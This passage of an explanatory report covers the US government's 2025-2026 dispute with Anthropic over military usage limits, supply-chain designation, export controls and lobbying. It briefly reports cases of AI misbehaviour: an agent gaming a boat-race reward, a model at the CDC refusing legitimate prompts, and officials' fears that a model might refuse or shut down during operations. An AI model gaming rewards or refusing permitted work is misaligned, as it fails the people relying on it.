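# Political conflict between governments and AI companies, and its effect on safety decisions

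## How a government can put pressure on an AI company

Since 2025, governments have publicly attacked individual AI companies, shut them out of public contracts and, in a few cases, told them who may use their models. The longest of these conflicts is between US President Donald Trump's administration and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. In June, a Commerce Department order took two newer Anthropic models offline. Governments outside the United States have blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor.

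Much of the conflict is about who decides what is safe. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, described the disagreement in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic holds that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War) holds that it, and not a private company, must decide whether its own tools are safe to use.

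### Four kinds of safety decision

Every large developer has some procedure for deciding how it trains, tests, safeguards, releases and limits a model. Officials can try to influence four kinds of decision within it or close to it:

- Limits on use are the rules for what customers may do with a model, which a developer normally writes into a usage policy. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.
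- Safeguards and training determine how the model behaves when somebody asks it for something dangerous. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the ones that look harmful.
- Release and access decisions settle who gets a model, and when. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos, a model with strong hacking ability, away from the general public and offered it to partners for defensive work.
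- Public disclosure and advocacy cover what a company tells the world about its models and which rules it argues for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay in January 2026 that called for a hard line against AI abuses by democratic governments.

A government that gets an AI company to drop a contractual limit on use still receives whatever model the developer trained, because such a limit can be separate from the model's safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes both kinds of restriction at Anthropic. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that records risk scores but cannot change what the model does, and Anthropic cannot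 see those scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was purely a contractual promise. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the military used the model.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had the reverse problem in 2025, when the commercial model it was using refused some legitimate prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix, and Lin found no sign that the agency had suspected malice or even carelessness. Changing a usage policy would not have helped, because the refusals came from the model and its safeguards.

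Officials can affect advocacy without asking for anything, which is not true of the other three. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions against Anthropic threatened to discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse of AI. If they are right, penalizing one company for its public statements reduces what people at other companies are willing to disclose.

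### The tools

Officials in the United States have five main tools short of new legislation. Governments elsewhere have also used a sixth, the outright block.

| Tool | Who can use it | Legal basis | Speed | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Any official | None needed | Immediate | Nobody, though customers and investors may react |
| Informal request | Any official | None needed | Hours to weeks | Nobody, formally |
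| Declining or ending a contract | The agency that buys | Procurement law and the contract itself | Days to months | That agency |
| Supply chain risk designation | Pentagon and military department heads under one statute, any agency head under another | A statute, with written findings | Days, or more than a month if the agency must hear the supplier first | The agency, and its contractors in covered work |
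| Export controls | The Commerce Department | Statute and regulations | As little as a day | The developer, and through it customers who have no link to the government |
| Blocking a service | Telecoms, privacy and other regulators, or courts | National law | Hours to days | Everybody in the country |

Criticism and informal requests can influence a company because of what it expects to happen next. In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, published in May 2026, unnamed sources at the top AI companies described cooperating with White House plans to vet new models, partly to avoid "more draconian steps". The Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade private parties but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. This limit is hard to enforce because a company that agrees to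 a request has no reason to sue, and without a lawsuit the public rarely sees the messages between the company and officials.

A government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers and can prefer one without finding another dangerous. In the United States, however, the Constitution limits a government's power to end a contract because of the contractor's speech. Since the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Umbehr*, courts have weighed the contractor's right to speak on public matters against the government's interests as a customer.

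A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product could endanger government systems. Two statutes allow it. The older one is Section 3252, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, in the U.S. Code. Only the secretary of defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use it, and only for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces. The secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials, find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. The statute does not require the secretary to warn the supplier. The secretary also needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials until Congress removed that requirement in December 2024.

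The newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), lets the head of any executive agency exclude a supplier under section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code. It covers information technology generally, including cloud services. The supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to object, but an agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can exclude the supplier first and give notice afterwards. A supplier can challenge the exclusion only in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which is why Anthropic had to bring two cases, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from CCIA, a technology trade association.

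The definitions also differ. Section 3252 covers the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while FASCSA covers the danger that "any person" may do so or may "otherwise manipulate" the product. The courts in California and Washington reached opposite results on Anthropic's exclusion in August and September 2026.

Export controls reach further because they regulate the seller. The Commerce Department can tell a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular item, without first consulting the public. It did this in August 2022 to halt sales of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China. The rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A developer that offers a model over the internet and cannot tell which users are foreign nationals may therefore have to switch it off for everyone. Anthropic's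 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June 2026 after an export control directive.

A government can block an AI service only within its own country. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back about a month later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth also warned Anthropic that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to put national defense orders first. Unlike the forms of pressure in the table, this would prevent the company from refusing the sale.

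### Declining to buy, and barring others from buying

An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can take its business elsewhere, and the supplier loses only that customer. If the agency also bars others from using the supplier, even companies that were content with the terms can no longer choose it.

How many companies this affects depends on how the order is written. Both statutes let an official order a contractor to exclude a particular supplier from subcontracts under a government contract. The Pentagon's regulations for Section 3252 exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally. A missile manufacturer barred from building Claude into a targeting system could still use it to draft job advertisements.

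On February 27, Hegseth went much further, writing on X that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this a secondary boycott, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized it. The announcement still led law firms to advise defense contractors to reconsider their ties to Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the government's actions.

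Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would have cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they had stayed in place. It made this estimate in a lawsuit, where it had every reason to stress the harm, but even a much smaller loss would far exceed the contract's value.

Winning in court does not restore a company's sales to the government. Lin held that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her ruling did not oblige it to buy anything. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had said in June that the switch to other suppliers was already about two-thirds complete. A government can therefore put pressure on a developer that depends heavily on its contracts by buying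 elsewhere, which is usually lawful and which a judge is unlikely to stop.

### Kaspersky, Huawei and JEDI

The United States had excluded technology suppliers before, and the best-known cases involved foreign companies. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to begin removing antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky within 90 days. Officials feared that the Russian government could exploit the software's deep access to computers. Congress turned the order into a government-wide ban that December, and in 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Kaspersky's argument that Congress had punished it without a trial. The restriction covered only government systems until June 2024, when the Commerce Department banned sales to all US customers.

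A US law of August 2018 stopped federal agencies from buying equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. From August 2020 it also stopped them from contracting with companies that used such equipment as a substantial part of their own systems, even if that use had nothing to do with government work. This comes close to what Hegseth announced for Anthropic, except that Congress voted for the Huawei restrictions and a federal judge in Texas upheld them. The Commerce Department separately restricted Huawei's access to American technology in 2019.

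In both cases the government feared that a foreign state could force the supplier to spy or sabotage. Congress had similar dangers in mind when it wrote the forerunner of Section 3252. In its 2012 instructions for applying that law, the Pentagon named "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". This history offers little guidance on an American company that openly insists on a contract term.

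The closest domestic precedent is the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, a cloud computing deal worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon awarded it to Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon, which many had expected to win, sued. It argued that Trump's hostility toward its founder, Jeff Bezos, who also owned *The Washington Post*, had biased the decision. A judge halted work on the contract in February 2020, but on the narrower ground that the Pentagon had probably made an error in assessing part of Microsoft's bid. In April, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that he had found no evidence of White House pressure on the staff who evaluated the bids. He could not reach a definite conclusion, however, because the White House had restricted what officials could tell him about their communications with it.

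The court later refused to dismiss Amazon's claim of bias, and in July 2021 the Pentagon canceled the contract, saying its needs had changed. In December 2022 it split the replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. No court ever ruled on whether Amazon had lost the original contract because the president disliked Bezos.

### Stated and unstated reasons

JEDI shows why it helps to distinguish stated reasons from unstated ones. Stated reasons are those officials give themselves, in an order, a memo, a speech or a court filing. Unstated reasons are those that others infer or report. An unstated reason does not make the stated one false, and hostility between an official and a company does not prove that it drove a decision. Four kinds of evidence, some stronger than others, can help show whether it did.

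Internal records are usually the best evidence of how a government reached a decision, especially if officials wrote them beforehand. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, after records showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question before his staff looked for an agency to request it. In Anthropic's case the main record was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown as the company engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo is a strong admission that press statements counted against the company, but it is weak evidence of how Trump and Hegseth reached their decision, because Michael finished it after they had announced their measures.

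The timing of a government's action can suggest a motive, but it often fits more than one. The announcements came on February 27, one day after Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms. Lin treated this as a sign of retaliation, meaning government punishment for protected speech. But February 27 was also the deadline Hegseth had set for accepting the terms, so the date alone doesn't show whether officials were angry about Amodei's public statement or about the refusal itself.

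Unequal or inconsistent treatment can suggest that a government's stated reason for acting against a company is not its real one. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and the day after it, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to behave this way. Comparisons with other suppliers need more care, because a rival that accepted the Pentagon's terms was not in the same position as Anthropic.

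Reporting from unnamed or former officials is often the earliest evidence of government pressure and the hardest to check. A former Pentagon speechwriter wrote in a 2019 book that Trump had told his defense secretary to "screw Amazon" out of the JEDI contract. Amazon used the passage in its lawsuit. Even if the account is accurate, it does not show that the people who scored the bids knew of the instruction or acted on it.

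Officials often have both kinds of reason, and American courts have a test for such cases. A company that claims retaliation must show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government can still win if it proves that it would have taken the same action anyway. A union of federal employees lost on this point in 2026. An appeals court accepted that a sheet of talking points issued with an executive order contained hostile remarks, but concluded that Trump would have signed the order without the hostility.

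## White House criticism of Anthropic in 2025

For most of 2025, officials in the Trump administration attacked Anthropic mainly in words, while federal agencies bought more of its products. The best-known critic was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar". He and his colleagues objected to the laws Anthropic lobbied for, the people it hired and the limits it put on law enforcement's use of Claude.

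### State laws, chips, hiring and surveillance

The first open dispute was over state AI laws. In spring 2025 the White House backed a ten-year ban on such laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large tax and spending package. Officials argued that 50 different rulebooks would cause chaos and slow American companies. Albergotti reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (2025) that Anthropic had lobbied members of Congress against the ban, and that this angered White House staff who worked on AI.

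Anthropic objected that the proposed ban on state AI laws would have stopped states from acting without creating any federal rules. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic then backed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. No other major AI lab did so, as Nolan noted in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). In December, Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court.

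The White House and Anthropic also disagreed about chip exports. In May the administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, hoping to draw both countries closer to the United States and crowd China out. Ben Buchanan, who had helped design the Biden administration's limits on such exports and was now advising Anthropic, opposed the deal. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, compared data centers abroad to factories that can make both cars and tanks. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July, Anthropic praised much of it in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* but also called for strict export controls and transparency standards.

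Officials also mentioned Buchanan at a White House meeting that spring, where they complained about Anthropic's hiring from the Biden administration. They named Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. Albergotti pointed out that Anthropic employed former Republican staff too. Sacks nevertheless took the hires as a sign that the company would not go along with his agenda, according to a *Wall Street Journal* profile that Crouse summarized in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (2025). Some of the ill feeling was personal, because Amodei had supported Kamala Harris and called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election.

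The disagreement most closely tied to Anthropic's own safety rules became public in September. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) cited two senior officials who said the company had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited domestic surveillance, which limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. Claude was the only leading model cleared for some top secret work, so contractors that Anthropic refused had no equal substitute for that work.

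The officials suspected Anthropic of applying its rules selectively, for political reasons. The policy's wording gave them some reason to, because it did not define domestic surveillance for police work and so left the company a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that police with legal authority may do such monitoring. But Anthropic's position had long been in effect, and the officials gave no example of an agency or contractor that it had treated more leniently.

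### The "woke AI" order

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers large language models that federal agencies buy and leaves the private market alone. Agencies may buy only models whose developers followed two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty.
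- Ideological neutrality: a model must be nonpartisan, and its developer must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's main example of ideology is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". One case it cites is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them.

New contracts must include both principles as terms. A supplier that breaks them gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it fails and the agency cancels the contract, the supplier pays to remove the model. A developer can comply with the neutrality rule fairly easily by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model), specifications or test results. The order also directs the budget office to make exceptions, where appropriate, for national security systems. That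 office had 120 days to write guidance, and agencies then had another 90 to adopt procedures, so the order could change few contracts before 2026.

This order concerns how a developer trains its model rather than what its usage policy allows. Neutrality is also hard to define. Biden's AI order had warned that AI systems could deepen existing inequities, and Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes Trump's view as the inverse. A developer that had trained its model to avoid discriminatory answers might now have to defend the same training as free of ideology. At the signing, Trump went beyond procurement and encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

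*The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials close to Sacks examined whether Claude was "woke AI". Whatever they concluded, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced a deal to offer Claude to every federal agency less than three weeks after Trump signed the order.

### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply

On October 13, 2025, Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark said that people who look closely at modern AI find "true creatures" that nobody fully understands.

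Clark gave several reasons for his fear. Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed to act as though it was aware of being a tool, and AI systems had started to write parts of the code for their successors. He also recalled a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, where he and Amodei then worked, in which an AI agent was supposed to win a boat race. Instead, it circled, crashed and caught fire because this scored more points, and it never finished. Clark's requests were milder than his imagery. He wanted AI companies to listen to the public, and he urged people to force them to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

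Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the rules or regulators meant to restrain it. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks meant more specifically that Anthropic frightens the government into adopting strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and that those rules then eliminate startups and open-source competitors.

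Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, joined in, attacking an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was using California to make law for the whole country. A few days later, Sacks wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states, as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. "Woke AI" describes SB 53 poorly, since the law is about safety protocols and has little to do with a model's politics.

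Sacks denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had just approved the Claude app for government use. He said Anthropic's own media strategy was to position itself as "a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). The remark shows that a senior White House official resented Anthropic's public statements months before Michael complained about them in his Pentagon memo.

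Amodei answered on October 21 with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He listed the company's federal contracts, its praise for the Action Plan and its hiring from both parties, and he quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval. He also cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most competitors' models.

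He kept his position on the main disagreements, defending SB 53 and arguing that selling advanced chips to China endangered American leadership more than a single state law could. He did not mention the surveillance limits.

### Testing the regulatory-capture charge

The economic argument behind Sacks's charge is serious. Safety rules have fixed costs, such as lawyers, testers and paperwork, which a company with billions in revenue can absorb more easily than a startup with ten employees. Anthropic already published safety protocols, so a law requiring everyone to do so would cost the company little. A modest disclosure law can also make it easier to pass stricter ones, including a licensing system like the "DMV for AI" that Sacks later accused Amodei of wanting.

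404 Media observed that many of the AI industry's harshest critics would agree with Sacks that talk of danger makes AI companies seem more powerful and valuable. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether Anthropic was hypocritical to express fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it.

Anthropic's hiring of Biden officials adds to the suspicion. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that the Biden administration planned to limit AI to a handful of large companies and warned his team against funding startups. MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI czar Sacks blasts Biden ties* (2026), an article on a conservative site, reports Sacks's argument that the officials behind that plan now work for Anthropic. If Andreessen's account is right, Anthropic, one of the large companies, hired people who had wanted to limit competition in its market.

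Anthropic's defenders respond partly by pointing to the accusers' own interests. Sacks came from the technology industry, and Elon Musk, who endorsed his attacks, owns a competing AI company. Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, said in *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* that when a major company accepts regulation, "it makes everyone in the industry look selfish". Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but his venture capital firm had invested in it. Anthropic's lobbying record is better evidence than the claims of people on either side who have a stake in the dispute.

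SB 53 is the hardest case for Sacks to explain. Amodei wrote that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $7 billion a year, so the law applied to it. A company that wanted to crush startups with paperwork would be unlikely to propose exempting them. The law could still burden large competitors more than Anthropic if they had disclosed less, but that is a much narrower complaint.

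Anthropic's opposition to the ban on state laws is better evidence for the charge. The ban would have blocked bad laws along with good ones, and Anthropic could not write an exemption for startups into every state's bill. State legislators considered about 600 AI bills in 2024 and passed about 100. A small company that sells across the country has to track them all. Anthropic answered that it preferred a single national standard but could not wait for Congress.

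But two other large developers, OpenAI and Google, pushed for the ban, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. If state rules mainly protected big companies from small ones, both companies should have welcomed them.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the states' activity, since most of those bills came before its 2025 campaign. Anthropic spent $360,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, while OpenAI spent $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending for the full year at $3.1 million. These figures exclude lobbying of state governments, where the influence Sacks complained of would have been strongest.

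Chip controls serve Anthropic's commercial interests more clearly, because they hold back its Chinese competitors while chipmakers such as Nvidia lose the sales. However, Anthropic had stopped selling its services to Chinese-controlled companies, which Amodei said cost it significant revenue.

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Albergotti concluded that Clark and Amodei were sincere. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but thought the company hypocritical, because its example makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build such systems. Their sincerity does not show whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger, since sincere people can still overestimate a risk, particularly one that makes their work look important.

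In April 2026, Sacks asked whether Anthropic's alarm about its Mythos model was a tactic, but also said that people should "take this seriously", according to AM 920 The Answer's *White House chief of staff meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026). On balance, the lobbying suggests that Anthropic favored rules it could comfortably live with, but does not show that it was trying to regulate startups out of business.

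### What changed in 2025

Anthropic's federal business grew during the dispute. The Pentagon signed its agreement for up to $200 million in July, after the company had already angered the White House over state laws. In August, GSA (2025) announced that agencies in all three branches of government could use Claude for up to a year for $1 each. FedScoop reported that dozens of agencies showed interest. The price was nominal, and OpenAI and Google made similar offers, but officials who wanted to punish Anthropic could have excluded it. Axios reported in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) that GSA ended the deal only in February 2026, after Trump's order to stop using the company's products.

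There is no public sign that the criticism led Anthropic to delay a model, loosen its surveillance rules or withdraw its support for SB 53. Its work on political bias is a possible exception. Amodei said that tests of the two newest Claude models showed rapid progress toward neutrality. The company had a stronger reason to work on this after the July order, but it may have done the same work anyway.

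Anthropic's tone did change. Amodei did not attend a White House dinner for technology executives in early September, but on December 4 he went to Washington to meet administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators (Jones, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, 2025). A spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive" and stressed the shared goal of winning the AI race. On December 2, Chhabra, one of the Biden officials whose hiring had annoyed the White House, testified for Anthropic before a Senate subcommittee on competition with China. In his statement, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he thanked the Republican chair for the opportunity.

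Nvidia's experience that year was different. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted looser export rules and made his case to Trump directly. The administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a limited version of its AI chips, in return for 15% of the revenue. Anthropic opposed this change. The government had more power over Nvidia than over Anthropic because Nvidia needed permission to sell its chips in China.

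## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026

In January 2026 the administration's dispute with Anthropic moved from the company's lobbying to its contracts. That month Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes an appeals court's account. This wording, also known as the "all lawful purposes" term, lets the government use a model for anything the law allows and stops the developer from adding its own limits. Anthropic had already loosened its usual rules for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

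The Pentagon could not easily stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic had been supplying the military since June 2024 and was the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Much of the military used Claude through software from Palantir, a data analysis company. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets, ran partly on Claude. In February, Michael was still planning to give staff more access to commercial models, including Claude, on classified and unclassified networks.

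### The February ultimatum

Axios reported in February that the US military had used Claude in the January operation in Venezuela that captured President Nicolás Maduro. Neither of Anthropic's limits ruled out such a raid, since people commanded it and it took place abroad. But the news drew attention to how close Claude had come to combat and upset some of Anthropic's employees.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the Pentagon's term. The Pentagon threatened to respond to a refusal by removing Claude from its systems, designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, or using the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop the limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the last two threats "inherently contradictory", because the designation implies that Anthropic is a danger while using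 the Act implies that Claude is essential.

The two threats contradict each other less than he suggested. An official could believe that Claude was valuable and that the problem was Anthropic's control over the terms of its use, in which case forcing the company to supply it without limits would make sense. The threats are much harder to reconcile if officials feared sabotage, because forcing a supplier that might sabotage a military system to keep supplying it does not make the supplier safer.

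Amodei published his refusal on February 26, a day before the deadline. He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the demand. He acknowledged that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and promised to help it switch without disrupting operations.

The same day, Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote on X that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If both men meant what they wrote, the two sides disagreed about whether a supplier could write those limits into a contract, but about hardly any use that the Pentagon was planning.

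Trump announced his decision on February 27. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", in a post that the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* quotes. He ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then wrote on X that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and his much wider ban on business between Anthropic and military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

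Anthropic replied later that day, still without having heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, the company promised to sue and told defense contractors that a designation could affect only their use of Claude on Pentagon work.

The formal steps took another week. On March 3, Hegseth approved a determination that using Claude in Pentagon systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", and Anthropic received the notice by email the next day. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the notice applied only to customers who used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. That scope matched what Anthropic had told its customers and was much narrower than what Hegseth had announced. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's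 products "as soon as practical", and within 180 days.

By then the United States was at war with Iran. Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at a nominal price, with help from Anthropic's engineers, until the switch was complete, as long as the government allowed it.

### What the two exceptions covered

Under Anthropic's exceptions, the military could still do most of what it was already doing with Claude. Based on Amodei's statements, the permitted and prohibited uses were roughly as follows.

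| Use of Claude | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations | Allowed |
| Partly autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine | Allowed |
| Targeting systems that leave a person in the decision | Allowed |
| Weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved | Prohibited with current models |
| Research to make such weapons more reliable | Allowed, and Anthropic offered to take part |
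| Lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | Allowed |
| Mass surveillance of Americans inside the country | Prohibited, even where it is legal |

In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, Amodei showed how much the weapons exception permits. The interviewer asked him about Claude's reported role in military targeting and about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International had described it as an unlawful US strike that killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Human Rights Watch had called for a war crimes investigation. Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that any such use would not have violated the company's limits.

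The weapons exception therefore depends on whether a person takes part in selecting and attacking a target, not on how many people the attack kills or how carefully anybody checks the model's suggestion. An officer who approved a long list of suggested targets in a few minutes would apparently satisfy it, even though the model's mistakes could get through almost as easily as if nobody had looked. Other rules, such as the laws of war, have to cover that danger.

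Amodei's answer also shows that Anthropic could not have known whether the Pentagon was respecting even these two exceptions. The exceptions would have restrained officials who took contracts seriously, and perhaps given an employee a reason to object, but they could not have stopped anyone determined to ignore them.

The surveillance exception protects only Americans, so it does not limit lawful spying on foreigners, however extensive. It also allows agencies to investigate individual Americans. Amodei gave no threshold at which surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, but he gave an example. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of the life of everyone in the population.

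Many real cases would be less clear. An agency might search purchased location data on everyone who attended a large protest to find a handful of suspects. Anthropic could reasonably call this mass surveillance even if the agency reasonably considered it an investigation. The Pentagon did not want to negotiate such decisions with a supplier.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main argument is that a company that adds its own prohibitions takes a share of the government's power over the military without answering to voters. Congress writes the laws that limit the military, courts interpret them, and an elected president commands the forces. Michael told reporters that Anthropic should "cross the Rubicon" and let the Pentagon decide how to use the technology it buys.

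Amodei accepted much of this reasoning. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his view, the exceptions concerned broad categories of use, which are a normal subject for a contract. But a ban on a category also rules out every operation within it, including ones nobody foresaw when the two sides signed. A commander who needed to carry out such an operation during a war would have to get the company's agreement, find another model or break the contract.

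In court, Pentagon officials warned that Anthropic might "attempt to disable its technology" during "warfighting operations", and government lawyers called the company an "unacceptable risk to national security". Two of the three appeals judges who heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits accepted this argument. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that their opinion described the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail.

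A deliberate shutdown seems unlikely on the public evidence. Anthropic could not technically enforce its limits on the Pentagon's version of Claude, and it was offering to continue its support during a war. More plausibly, a model might refuse a legitimate order because of how its developer trained it. This would be a serious fault in a military system, but, as with the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a different contract term would not have prevented it.

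A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. The Pentagon needs future versions of a model as well as the current one, and a developer that objects to how the military uses its product can decline to supply the next one. An agency that has built its targeting software around a single model would then have to choose between keeping an outdated system and replacing it in a hurry.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael made a related point at a defense industry conference in September. He said the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", whether or not it had a dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind. That is a good reason to buy from more companies, but not a reason to exclude one. The Pentagon would depend less on each supplier if it could use Claude alongside several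 rivals than if it could use only the rivals.

### Anthropic's argument

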